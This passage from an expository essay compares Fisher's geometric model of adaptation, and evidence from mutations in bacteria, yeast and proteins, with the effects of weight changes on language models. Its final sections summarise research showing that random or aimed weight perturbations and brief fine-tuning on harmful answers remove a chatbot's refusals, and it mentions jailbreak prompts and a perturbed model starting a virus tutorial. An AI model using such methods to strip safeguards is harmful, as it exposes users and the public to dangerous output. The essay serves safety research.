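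If a mutation affecting m traits has a total length proportional to m^b, then in Fisher's model the speed of adaptation is proportional to m^(2b−1) times a factor that shrinks as the standardised step grows. When the effect on each trait stays the same as m rises, b is ½ and m^(2b−1) is constant, so affecting more traits only slows adaptation. When the effect on each trait grows with m, b is above ½, and adaptation speeds up with m before it slows down.

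The dispute is therefore partly about whether b really exceeds ½. Hermisson and McGregor (2008) objected that one region of the mouse genome may contain several mutations. In one of their examples, two mutations affect ten traits each and have four in common, so together they look like one mutation affecting 16 traits. If each mutation shifts its traits by 1 unit in random directions, the typical combined shift per trait is 1.12. For two mutations with 20 traits each and 12 in common, which look like one mutation affecting 28 traits, it is 1.20. Merging separate mutations can thus make b appear to exceed ½ even when it doesn't for single mutations.

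The number of traits one mutation affects is open to argument. In *The many faces of pleiotropy* (2013), Paaby and Rockman trace much of the difficulty to biologists using the word "pleiotropy" for different things. Tenaillon adds that measurement error affects the counts and that nobody can measure the side effects of a mutation that kills its carrier. The number also depends on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* describes removing the same 100 regulatory genes from two strains of one yeast species. About 85% of the effects on other genes' activity differed between the strains.

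### Inferring n from harm

Biologists can also estimate n without listing any traits. At the optimum, a mutation's harm is proportional to the sum of its squared effects on n traits. With one trait, most mutations do very little harm and a few do a lot. With hundreds of traits, the large and small effects average out, and nearly every mutation does about the same harm. If the effects on traits follow a bell curve,

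n = 2 × (average harm)² / (variance of harm).

(Tenaillon's review has the ratio the other way up, but its own formulas for the mean and variance lead to this version.)

A system's *effective dimension* is the number of equally important traits that would produce the same pattern of effects as its actual traits. If the traits have unequal sensitivities λ, the effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ². A system with 99 traits of sensitivity 1 and one of sensitivity 100 has an effective dimension of about 4, because the one sensitive trait dominates.

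A different method uses populations that are too small for selection to work well. Chance lets some harmful mutations spread in them, and the more traits there are to maintain, the further fitness falls before it levels off. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, derive the level it reaches, as a share of the maximum:

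F = (1 − 1/(2N − 1))^(n/Q).

N is the effective population size and Q describes how fitness falls with distance. If Q = 1, a population of 15 would settle at 70% of maximum fitness with 10 traits and at 21% with 45.

Researchers grew the virus ΦX174 for 450 generations at five population sizes, from 15 to 1,250, and reanalysed published data on vesicular stomatitis virus. The table lists their results alongside others that Tenaillon collected.

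| Organism | Evidence | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Spread of harm among mutations | 0.5 |
| Yeast | Spread of harm among mutations | 1 |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Spread of harm among mutations | 3 |
| *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium | Beneficial mutations | about 3 |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | Beneficial mutations | 26 |
| *E. coli* | Accumulated harm and its repair | 9 |
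| Vesicular stomatitis virus | Fitness of small populations | 10 |
| ΦX174 | Fitness of small populations | 45 |

An organism cannot have half a trait, and it is hard to believe that a virus with 11 genes is more complex than *E. coli*, which has over 4,000. The methods evidently measure different things. Tenaillon suggests that the first three figures reflect how many traits a typical mutation affects, not how many the organism has.

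The virus estimates have problems too. The formula contains only the ratio n/Q, so the estimates of n depend on the value chosen for Q. Tenaillon and colleagues took Q to be about 1, but Tenaillon favoured 2 in a later review, which would double both estimates. The method also requires mutations to be rare, but the experimenters had used a chemical to raise the rate in ΦX174 to 0.1 per virus per generation, so a population of 1,250 gained about 125 new mutations every generation.

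Still, every estimate is tiny compared with the number of letters in the organism's genome. The square root in Fisher's formula also reduces the effect of differences between the estimates. The standard magnitude for *E. coli* is 67% of the distance to the optimum if it has 9 dimensions, and 39% if it has 26. If each of its genes counted as a trait, the standard magnitude would be about 3%.

### Dimensions that depend on the gene or the weakest trait

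Perhaps no single n describes a whole organism. In *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, Yıldırım and James (2026) grouped the genes of mice, fruit flies and yeast by how strongly selection acts against changes to them. Mutations tended to be more harmful, and more uniformly so, in genes that are more active and interact with more other genes, as Fisher's model predicts when n is larger. Differences between genes fitted the model better than differences between species did. If AI systems are similar, the safe step size could depend on which part of the system someone changes.

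Fisher's model also assumes that every trait always affects fitness. In a January 2026 preprint, *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish instead assume that fitness equals the score of the worst trait. Suppose three traits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so fitness is 0.5. A mutation that lowers the first score to 0.6 leaves fitness unchanged, so selection does not act against it. If a later mutation raises the worst score to 0.95, fitness rises only to 0.6, instead of the 0.8 it would have reached without the earlier mutation.

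Labourel and colleagues found that, despite so much hidden damage, the shortfall in fitness that a population settles at grows with the number of traits comparably to how it does in Fisher's model. But a test that measures only an overall score, or only the worst failure, would miss the damage until someone fixed the weakest trait.

### What the yeast mutants were hiding

In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) looked for hidden effects directly. They took 292 yeast mutants from an earlier experiment in which yeast adapted to limited glucose, with fresh food every 48 hours. Most carried a single beneficial mutation. Each had a DNA barcode, so the researchers could grow all the mutants in one flask with their ancestor and track which became more common.

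The study used 45 environments. Twenty-five were the home environment or slight variations on it, such as one with slightly more glucose. The other 20 were much harsher or stranger, with added salt or drugs, or with six days between feedings.

The researchers never measured a trait such as cell size. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each mutant and a column for each environment, and asked how few hidden traits could reproduce it. In their model, a mutant's fitness in an environment is

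p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ,

where each p is the mutation's effect on one hidden trait and each e is that trait's importance in the environment. If two mutants always rise and fall together, one hidden trait is enough for both.

In environments similar to the one where the mutants evolved, eight hidden traits could be distinguished from measurement noise. The first explained 95% of the variation and was little more than each mutant's average fitness. The three smallest together explained about 1%, and an experimenter with less precise measurements would have missed them.

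They then used the eight traits to predict how 232 mutants not used to build the model would do in the 20 distant environments. The predictions explained between 29% and 95% of the variation. In salty food, the first trait alone predicted worse than guessing the average for every mutant, while all eight explained 72%. With six days between feedings, the five largest traits explained 25% and all eight explained 46%, so the three smallest traits, which barely mattered in the home environment, provided nearly half of the model's predictive power.

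Mutants with a disabled IRA1 gene were the fittest in their home environment, apparently because they don't switch to storing carbohydrate when glucose runs low, which lets them start growing sooner when it returns. In salt or during long fasts, they did far worse than their ancestor. Mutants in two other genes, PDE2 and GPB2, were about equally fit at home, but only the PDE2 mutants were especially sensitive to salt. Kinsler and colleagues call such mutations locally modular and globally pleiotropic, meaning that they affect few traits that matter at home and more that matter elsewhere.

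A follow-up from the same laboratory found that the number of traits that matter did not increase when mutants were moved away from the environment they had adapted to. In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) tested about 4,000 mutants in three environments, with roughly 20 small variations of each environment. For mutants that had adapted to a 48-hour cycle, they detected four hidden traits in that cycle, three in a 24-hour cycle and three or four in salt. These traits were only partly the same across environments. They interpret this to mean that a few functions limit growth in any one environment, and that a new environment changes which functions those are.

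In a commentary, Udekwu and Marx (2026) take this as a sign that side effects are fairly predictable. That may not hold for other systems, because all three settings were laboratory flasks of the same glucose-limited medium, and many of the variations were similar. Side effects were less predictable in other yeast experiments. In *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation*, populations that had adapted to the same acetic acid conditions ended up with every combination of better and worse growth at 21 °C and 37 °C.

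The yeast results suggest that when people test a system in only a few conditions, the number of side effects they see is a lower limit. Measurements in 25 conditions can reveal at most 25 hidden traits, and Kinsler and colleagues expect the true number to be well above the eight they detected. But precise tests in conditions close to the usual ones are more useful than they seem, because in yeast they picked up faint signs of effects that became large in other conditions.

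### Counting the behaviours of a language model

The number of weights in a language model is at best an upper limit on n. Tenaillon describes an experiment in which small neural networks evolved by mutation to reproduce simple or complicated curves. The networks' effective dimension depended more on the difficulty of the task than on their size. If that holds for language models, n could be far below the number of weights but still large, because people ask these models to do many different things.

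It is also unclear which count is right. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, one direction accounted for 49% of the safety sensitivity in the top 64. By the formula for unequal traits, this limits the effective dimension of those 64 directions to 1/0.49², or about 4. For science questions, where the share was 27%, the limit is about 14. Both numbers come from 100 examples. Like the results for yeast near their home environment, they describe responses to small changes under familiar conditions, in this case familiar prompts. They could miss behaviour that matters only in long conversations or when the model is using tools.

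A version of the yeast experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could make several hundred altered copies of one model, some by randomly changing its weights and some by fine-tuning, and score every copy on several hundred behaviours. They would count the hidden traits that stand out from noise, then check whether the count levels off as they add more behaviours. Repeating the test in another language, or with the model acting as an agent, would show whether new traits appear or the same traits change in importance. The scores would have to be precise. With 500 prompts, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which could easily hide effects as faint as the smallest three in yeast.

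Fisher's formula gives a second, independent estimate of n. Suppose random changes are a fifth as long as the distance to the best achievable scores. If 38% of them help, n should be about 10, and if 16% help, it should be about 100. The researchers would have to measure both the change and the distance in behaviour, not in weights. If the two estimates of n disagreed badly, the random changes would not fit Fisher's assumptions, and the researchers could not use his formula to set a step size for that model.

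## What mutations in microbes show about size and damage

In 1930, Fisher could cite only conspicuous mutations, and almost all of them were harmful. Biologists can now test tens of thousands of mutations in one microbe at once and measure the *distribution of fitness effects*, which shows how many new mutations are harmful, neutral or beneficial, and how large their effects are.

Fisher's model predicts how this distribution should change as an organism adapts. On the fitness curve e^(−z²/2), a jump of length r at an angle θ to the optimum changes the logarithm of fitness by

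zr cos θ − r²/2.

For small effects, a change of 0.02 in the logarithm of fitness is a change of about 2% in fitness. As before, the average change is −r²/2 at any distance from the optimum. The typical spread around that average is zr/√n, so it shrinks as the organism approaches the optimum. For example, in an organism with 25 traits, mutations of size 0.2 lower fitness by about 2% on average. When the organism's distance from the optimum halves from 1 to 0.5, fewer mutations help, as in the earlier example with 100 traits, but the share that lower fitness by more than about 6% also falls, from 16% to 2%.

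The spread divided by the average harm is 1/x, where x is the standardised step. A mutation with a large x therefore does nearly the same harm wherever the organism starts, while the effect of a mutation with a small x depends mostly on the starting point.

### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the distribution of mutations' fitness effects in *E. coli* before and after a long period of adaptation. The bacteria came from an experiment in which 12 populations have spent more than 75,000 generations adapting to the same low-sugar food. By generation 50,000, their fitness had typically risen by about 70%.

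The researchers inserted a piece of foreign DNA at random places in the genome, which usually disables the gene it lands in. Each collection of mutants contained more than 100,000 different insertions and covered over 78% of the genes. They then grew each collection in the usual food for several days and used DNA sequencing to track every mutant.

Most insertions changed fitness by less than 2–3%, and among the rest, harmful ones far outnumbered beneficial ones. The share of insertions that raised fitness by more than 3% fell from 0.9% in the ancestors to 0.5% in bacteria from generation 50,000. The average effect showed no consistent trend. A second, finer-resolution set of measurements followed one population through its early, fast adaptation.

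| Generation | Fitness gained so far | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

The falling share of beneficial insertions and the steady average both fit Fisher's model. The steady harmful share fits only if the harmful insertions are large steps with a high x. That is plausible for insertions that disable a gene, and Couce and colleagues found that insertions that harmed the ancestor mostly stayed harmful.

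The most harmful insertions fit Fisher's model less well. Couce and colleagues called a gene essential if disabling it reduced fitness by more than 30%, and the ancestor had 557 such genes. Over 50,000 generations, 77 other genes became essential in at least one population and 97 stopped being essential. Most of the 97 came from a single population that had duplicated more than 300 of its genes, which left it with spare copies. In the other populations, more genes became essential than stopped being so. Fisher's model does not predict this, because under the model extreme effects should become milder as the organism adapts.

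These experiments can't test Fisher's claim about size directly. An insertion usually disables a gene, and researchers can't insert half as much to check whether the harm falls to a quarter. The effect on fitness doesn't measure the size of the step either, because a long step can be neutral. For example, at distance 1 from the optimum, a jump of length 1 at 60 degrees to the direct line leaves fitness unchanged. Fisher's argument also implies that half of the tiniest mutations help, but the data can't show whether this is true because the measurements can't reliably distinguish effects below about 3% from noise.

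### Beneficial mutations that stop being beneficial

Most of the insertions that were beneficial at generation 2,000 had not been beneficial in the ancestor. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at generation 2,000, while 76.9% had become neutral and 17.2% harmful. As a group, the effects of these formerly beneficial insertions looked like those of a random sample of all insertions.

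In Fisher's model, a beneficial mutation can become harmful once the organism has moved closer to the optimum, because the same jump may now carry it past. *Patterns of Fitness and Gene Expression Epistasis Generated by Beneficial Mutations* (2024) also mentions that two beneficial mutations may together overshoot. Most of the mutations here became neutral rather than harmful, however, and Couce and colleagues suggest redundancy as the reason. Many of the beneficial insertions fell in groups of genes that serve the same process. Once one mutation has shut down a useless process, a second that does the same has no effect, whereas in Fisher's model it would move the organism just as far as the first.

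Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, found even less consistency in another population from the same long experiment. By generation 6,500 it had split into two types, one better at growing on glucose and the other at surviving once the glucose had gone. The ancestor had larger improvements available than either type, as Fisher would expect. But the effect of disabling a gene in one type was almost uncorrelated with its effect in the other, even when both grew in the same flask. Repeated measurements on the same type agreed closely, so noise can't explain the lack of correlation. The overall distribution of effects was far more predictable than the effect of any single mutation, so a list of changes known to be safe for one version of a system may be a poor guide to the next version.

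### Yeast that became more fragile

Johnson, Martsul and colleagues (2019), in *Higher fitness yeast genotypes are less robust to deleterious mutations*, measured the effects of hundreds of insertion mutations in yeast strains of differing fitness. In fitter strains, the insertions did more harm on average and their effects varied more widely. Both results contradict the simple version of Fisher's model, in which the average should stay the same and the spread should shrink as fitness rises.

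A different fitness curve could explain the average harm. If the logarithm of fitness fell in proportion to distance from the optimum instead of squared distance, fitness would come to a sharp point at the optimum, and halving the distance would roughly double the average harm from a small random mutation. But the spread of effects among mutations of a given size would stay the same, so the wider variation would still need another explanation.

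The strains came from a cross between two distantly related yeasts and differed at tens of thousands of places in the genome. In *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, Johnson and Desai (2022) tested whether ordinary adaptation has the same effect. They took yeast from six points in an evolution experiment lasting up to 10,000 generations and put the same 91 insertions into 144 strains. In populations that had adapted to rich food at 30 °C, the average harm grew over time, but it rose with fitness less than half as steeply as in the cross. In populations that had adapted to a different food at 37 °C, the average harm showed no consistent trend.

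The effects of individual insertions varied widely, even in the rich food. Of 77 insertions with enough data, 33 became more harmful or less beneficial as the yeast got fitter, and 9 changed the other way. The yeast's overall fitness explained only 18% of the variation in a typical insertion's effect. A model that let the effect change abruptly at some point in each population explained 54%, which suggests that particular later mutations had changed how much the cell depended on the disabled gene.

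Johnson and Desai offer a tentative explanation based on bottlenecks. In a car factory where engines take longest to build, a slow wheel team barely affects output. If the engine team speeds up, cars start waiting for wheels, and the wheel team's delays reduce output. Yeast growing in rich food also needs several processes that can't replace one another, such as copying DNA and building cell walls, so improving one makes faults in the others more harmful. Adaptation to heat may depend less on these processes. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) describes related evidence that slow-growing strains are less sensitive to an antibiotic that blocks protein production.

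Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, show that the same pattern can arise without any particular bottleneck. If a system's performance depends on very many interactions between its parts, a system that performs well probably has more helpful interactions than harmful ones. Changing a part involved in many of these interactions will then, on average, disrupt more helpful ones than harmful ones, and the average harm is greater in better systems. The argument doesn't depend on the parts being genes, but we can't assume that a language model's weights interact in the way it requires.

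*E. coli* may have shown no such increase in average harm for several reasons. Couce and colleagues point out that their bacteria had adapted to the conditions of the test, whereas the crossed yeast strains had inherited their differences. Johnson and Desai suggest that a trend made up of many separate interactions will be weaker when fewer mutations separate the strains, and their strains differed by only tens or hundreds. The choice of insertions also matters. The reviewers of Johnson and Desai's paper noted that the 91 insertions were the 8% with detectable effects out of about 1,147 in the earlier study. If the average harm from that 8% rose by one percentage point, the average over all insertions would rise by only 0.08 points, which a study of the whole genome could easily miss.

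### Starting further from the optimum

Organisms that start further from the optimum should have more and larger improvements available. Perfeito, Sousa and colleagues tested this in *Rates of Fitness Decline and Rebound Suggest Pervasive Epistasis* (2013), using 23 strains of *E. coli* that had accumulated harmful mutations in an earlier experiment. The strains' fitness ranged from 77% to 99% of their ancestor's. The researchers let large populations of each strain evolve for 240 generations.

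The least fit strains improved most. A strain that started 10 percentage points lower gained 7.7 points more on average, and starting fitness explained 63% of the variation in the gains. In simulations of Fisher's model with nine traits, the difference was 8.4 points. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model because Perfeito and colleagues chose the number of traits and the size of mutations partly to fit these gains. They also fitted the model to the earlier decline, in which fitter strains lost more fitness than unfit ones. The observed trend in that decline was about twice as steep as the simulated one, although the margins of error overlapped.

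Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, damaged one part of the cell to see how much repair would follow. They replaced EF-Tu, a protein that *E. coli* needs to build its other proteins, with versions from other bacteria and a reconstructed ancestral version. Populations then evolved for 1,000 generations, and the researchers sequenced six from each starting strain. They detected no mutations in the protein-building machinery in populations from the three strains with at most a slight defect. They found 5, 10 and 12 in those from the three strains with severe defects, which had reduced fitness by 19% to 35% per generation.

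Fisher's model predicts this pattern, but the count misses improvements too small to spread. In the damaged strains, about one repair spread, and then mutations elsewhere in the cell took over before the machinery had fully recovered. Other explanations of why evolution slows down, including Reddy and Desai's, also predict that the worst strains improve fastest. The experiments therefore support the role of distance more strongly than they support Fisher's geometry.

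### Several mutations at once

Biologists can vary step size more directly by changing the number of mutations an organism carries. Suppose each mutation multiplies fitness by 0.9. One mutation leaves 90% of the original fitness, two leave 81% and three leave 73%, so the logarithm of fitness falls by the same amount each time. If each new mutation lowers the logarithm by more than the last one did, harm grows faster than the number of mutations, and if each lowers it by less, harm grows more slowly.

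In Fisher's model, m random jumps of length r raise the squared distance from the optimum by mr² on average, as much as a single random jump of length r√m. The number of mutations therefore corresponds to the square of the step size, so if average harm grows with r², then harm, measured as lost log fitness, grows in proportion to the number of mutations. If harm grew faster than that, large steps would be even more dangerous than Fisher's rule implies. For example, if an organism starts at the optimum and its log fitness falls with the sixth power of distance, doubling the number of mutations would multiply the harm by 8.

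Elena and Lenski (1997), in *Test of synergistic interactions among deleterious mutations in bacteria*, made 225 strains of *E. coli* with one, two or three mutations each. The logarithm of average fitness fell almost in a straight line as the number of mutations rose, as Fisher's model predicts with the usual curve. They also tested 27 pairs of mutations whose separate effects they knew. Several pairs did significantly more or less harm than their separate effects implied, but neither was more common. Fisher's model predicts this too, since two random jumps are as likely to reinforce each other as to partly cancel out.

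Three mutations are too few to reveal whether the decline steepens as more are added, and other combinations in *E. coli* have given different results. *Positive Epistasis Drives the Acquisition of Multidrug Resistance* (2009) describes 103 pairs of mutations. Each mutation makes the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic but slows their growth. On average, two mutations slowed growth by less than twice as much as one, and 68% of the pairs did less harm than expected. But these mutations were chosen because they confer resistance, so they are not a random sample.

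*Mutations to Less-Preferred Synonymous Codons in a Highly Expressed Gene* reports that five changes to one gene together lowered fitness significantly more than their separate effects predicted, so harm grew faster than the number of changes. The changes altered the gene's DNA but not the protein it encodes. The result comes from a single combination, and perhaps only the three changes that lowered fitness by themselves contributed to the combined effect.

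More complex organisms may be more prone to this kind of accelerating harm. *Epistasis between Beneficial Mutations and the Phenotype-to-Fitness Map for a ssDNA Virus* mentions some evidence that mutations tend to weaken one another's effects in simple genomes and strengthen them in complex ones. Backup systems could be the reason. If two genes can do the same job, losing one does little harm, but losing both may be fatal.

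### A margin that runs out

Proteins are the clearest example of a system that can absorb a few changes and then fail. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. In *Thermodynamic Prediction of Protein Neutrality*, Bloom, Silberg and colleagues (2005) assume that each random substitution of one amino acid for another raises or lowers the stability of the fold, that these effects add up, and that the protein works as long as its stability stays above a threshold. In a large collection of measurements, the average substitution lowered stability by 0.9 kilocalories per mole. A protein whose stability is 3 kilocalories per mole above the threshold could therefore keep working after three average substitutions, but would stop working after a fourth.

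Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on an enzyme that lets bacteria survive the antibiotic ampicillin. They copied its gene up to five times with an error-prone method and counted how many copies still worked. They did the same with a version of the enzyme that has one substitution that makes it more stable. The table gives the share of copies that worked, relative to unmutated genes that went through the same test.

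| Average number of substitutions | Ordinary enzyme | Stabilised enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 92% |
| 1.8 | 62% | 73% |
| 2.7 | 37% | 61% |
| 3.6 | 24% | 38% |
| 4.5 | 17% | 27% |

Each extra substitution in the ordinary enzyme disabled about a third of the genes that still worked. The stabilised enzyme lost little at first and then declined at a similar rate. Each single protein fails abruptly at a threshold, but neither column shows a sudden drop. According to the theory, this is because the copies reach their thresholds after different numbers of substitutions, and after the first few, each new substitution pushes roughly the same fraction of the survivors past theirs.

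*Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein* (Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues, 2016) reports the brightness of 51,715 variants of a jellyfish protein that glows green, with up to 15 substitutions each. Harm clearly grew faster than the number of substitutions. At least three quarters of single substitutions dimmed the protein, mostly by a little, and 9.4% dimmed it more than fivefold. Half of the variants with five substitutions were completely dark. (The published abstract gives the number of substitutions as four.) Substitutions that are severe on their own can't fully explain this, because at most about 39% of variants with five substitutions would have contained one.

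Adding up the separate effects of the substitutions on log brightness explained 70% of the variation between variants. Sarkisyan and colleagues explained about 95% by instead assuming that substitutions gradually reduce a hidden quantity, probably stability, and that brightness collapses once this quantity falls below a threshold. Up to 30% of variants with several substitutions were much dimmer than the separate effects predicted, but there was almost no such interaction in variants close to the original protein.

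A simple formula for this kind of decline appears in *Designed active-site library reveals thousands of functional GFP variants* (2023):

brightness = e^(−αn − βn²),

where n is here the number of substitutions and β measures how much they reinforce one another. If α and β are both 0.05, one substitution leaves 90% of the brightness, four leave 37% and eight leave less than 3%. If α is 0.1 and β is zero, one substitution again leaves 90%, but eight leave 45%. Someone who had tested only single substitutions could not tell these two proteins apart.

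The position of the threshold varies even between similar proteins. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (2022) compares four fluorescent proteins, all of which failed abruptly as substitutions accumulated. Two tolerated only three or four substitutions, and the other two tolerated about twice as many. Most variants that still glowed brightly after one substitution were less tolerant of further changes than the original protein, so they had lost some of their margin. If a language model's refusals depend on a similar hidden margin, counting refusals after each update would not show how much of it is left.

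### The same count, very different damage

As with edits to code, the number of changes can be a poor measure of the size of a step. Venkataram and colleagues replaced the EF-Tu protein in *E. coli* with proteins that differed from it by 1 to 62 amino acids, and those with more differences did not always do more damage.

| Source of the replacement EF-Tu | Amino acids changed | Effect on fitness per generation |
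|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella typhimurium* | 1 | +0.5% |
| Reconstructed ancestral version | 21 | −34.4% |
| *Yersinia enterocolitica* | 24 | −3.0% |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 51 | −19.0% |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 62 | −35.0% |

Among the four versions from living bacteria, those with more differences did more harm. But the ancestral version, with 21 differences, did more than ten times as much damage as the *Yersinia* version with 24. None of these changes were random, because the living versions had already survived natural selection in other bacteria. That probably explains why 24 simultaneous changes to an essential protein reduced *E. coli*'s fitness by only 3%, while five random substitutions are enough to stop half the variants of a fluorescent protein from glowing.

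## What random changes to a language model's weights do

Anyone who has a language model's weights can set the length of a random change to them, which biologists can't do with a mutation. They draw a random number for every weight, multiply all the numbers by a chosen noise level, add the results to the weights and test the altered copy. Repeating this with more and more noise gives a curve of damage against step size. Because the direction is random, this is the closest AI research comes to Fisher's thought experiment.

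Noise of 0.003 typically moves each weight by 0.003. The length of the whole step is the noise level times the square root of the number of weights, or about 250 for a model with 7 billion weights.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four open chatbots, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scaled the noise to each layer's weights, so that a step of 0.1 was a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. They then sent each altered copy 80 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases.

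Each model kept refusing at about its original rate until the step reached a certain size, beyond which refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues named the region of smaller steps the *safety basin*. It was wider in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than in the 7-billion version. The 7-billion model's scores on exam questions in algebra, history and foreign policy changed more gradually than its refusal rate, and two of the three scores peaked slightly away from the original weights.

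In sample replies, a copy of Llama 2 with its weights moved by 0.25 in one direction added up a company's software budget correctly, but it also began a tutorial on creating viruses, which the original model had refused to write. A copy moved equally far in the opposite direction refused to write the tutorial but couldn't do the sum. Steps of 0.5 in either direction produced gibberish.

Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so this method counts it as compliance. The models at the far ends of the curves are therefore broken rather than dangerous. But Llama 2 wrote fluently up to a step of about 0.4, and by then it had stopped refusing. Peng and colleagues found a similar basin when a second AI model judged whether each reply was safe.

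They summarised each basin in a score called VISAGE, which averages

100 − (percentage of harmful requests that the copy does not refuse)

over random steps between −0.5 and 0.5. Llama 2 scored 85.3. (For Vicuna, another of the four, the paper gives both 73.3 and 77.4.) As defined, the average leaves out any step after which the copy refuses nothing. A model that refused everything up to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, and so would a model whose basin was four times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe the score as the basin's average depth and suggest measuring width separately, and for a limit on step size, width is what matters.

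VISAGE is meant to predict how easily fine-tuning will break a model. The evidence is a comparison of two models. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of harmful requests, and Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score, complied with 89.2%. This is the order VISAGE predicts, but the gap is small and two models can't establish a trend.

The basin also depends on how people use the model. When Peng and colleagues removed the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, the score of one version of Mistral fell from 74.1 to 20.8, even though its weights had not changed.

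A random change can even make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tried "jailbreaks", prompts that attackers had designed to defeat a particular model's refusals, and found that some slightly altered copies resisted them much better than the original. Fisher's model predicts this, since a system that is failing a test has room to improve on it. For Llama 2, however, the result is based on only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

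### Random, worst and trained directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, this time with the same noise level for every weight. They found basins for these abilities too. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not change with noise up to 0.0015. The coding score started at 88% and fell to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

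Larger models had wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had almost no basin, while the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Models of similar size also differed. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower.

Chen and colleagues also estimate, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals unchanged at noise of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02. These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same model can no longer write code at 0.006, and the paper's description of this test gives a maximum of 0.003. The finding that most directions leave refusals unchanged up to some noise level is more credible than the figure of 0.01.

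They then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. Along it, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Training directions fell in between. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and moved the original model's weights towards and past each one. The basin looked much like the one for random noise in the direction of the developer's own further training, and it was narrower in the direction of training on general instructions. In the direction of ten training steps on harmful answers, the model's refusals collapsed quickly while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. This fits the lopsided basin that Yang and colleagues measured when they developed AsFT.

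A further test compared training on secure code with training on code that contained hidden security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that training on the flawed code made models give hostile and dangerous answers to unrelated questions. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions, but the basin for refusals was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code.

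Random and worst-case steps differ so much because a random step is spread over many directions. At noise of 0.003, a random step of length 250 moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction, while a step of the same length aimed in the most damaging direction moves it the full 250 that way.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every direction, and it shows how little protection a basin gives against a badly aimed step. Suppose that a model scores p on average after random noise of level σ. After any update of length s, followed by the same kind of noise, its average score is at least

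Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is 90% and σ is 0.003, the guaranteed score is down to 50% once s reaches 0.0038. The random steps that the model tolerates at this noise level are about 65,000 times as long. Even a short training run on harmful data moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.071, nearly 20 times too far for the guarantee to be of use.

### Whether the floor is flat

A model can change inside the basin while its score stays flat, because in these tests it always writes the most probable fragment of text. If the probability of starting with a refusal falls from 99% to 60%, the model still refuses every time, although it has lost most of its margin over the alternatives. When Chen and colleagues scored models by the probability assigned to the right answer, the curve was smooth and had no flat floor.

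They argue that the basin isn't just a by-product of pass/fail scoring, because altered copies often reworded their answers and still got them right. Refusals could still have a hidden margin, as the fluorescent proteins do.

Their smoother measurements also allow a rough test of Fisher's rule that average harm grows with the square of the step. They trained two small models with 127 million weights, one in the ordinary way and one with random noise of 0.01 added to its weights throughout training. They then added noise to the finished models and measured the loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the rise in loss with a square law matched to the ordinary model at noise of 0.01.

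| Noise | Ordinary model | Square law | Model trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

For the ordinary model, the square law holds up to about 0.01. Beyond that, extrapolating it from small steps underestimates the damage, by a factor of two at 0.02 and four at 0.03. (The smallest rises are imprecise because the paper gives losses to only two decimal places.) Training with noise made the model far more tolerant of random changes and raised its loss before the test by only 0.06. It also forgot less during later fine-tuning. The experiment didn't test refusals in a large chatbot, so these results may not apply to them.

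### Why a model of Fisher's kind has an edge

Fisher's model gives a second reason to expect a sudden failure, and this reason doesn't depend on how the language model writes its answers. The derivation below follows from Fisher's model and is not a result from the literature.

Suppose that a system works as long as it stays within distance R of the optimum, and that it now stands at distance z. In many dimensions a random jump of length r is nearly always close to sideways, so the system lands at a distance of about √(z² + r²). It therefore starts to fail when r is about

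√(R² − z²).

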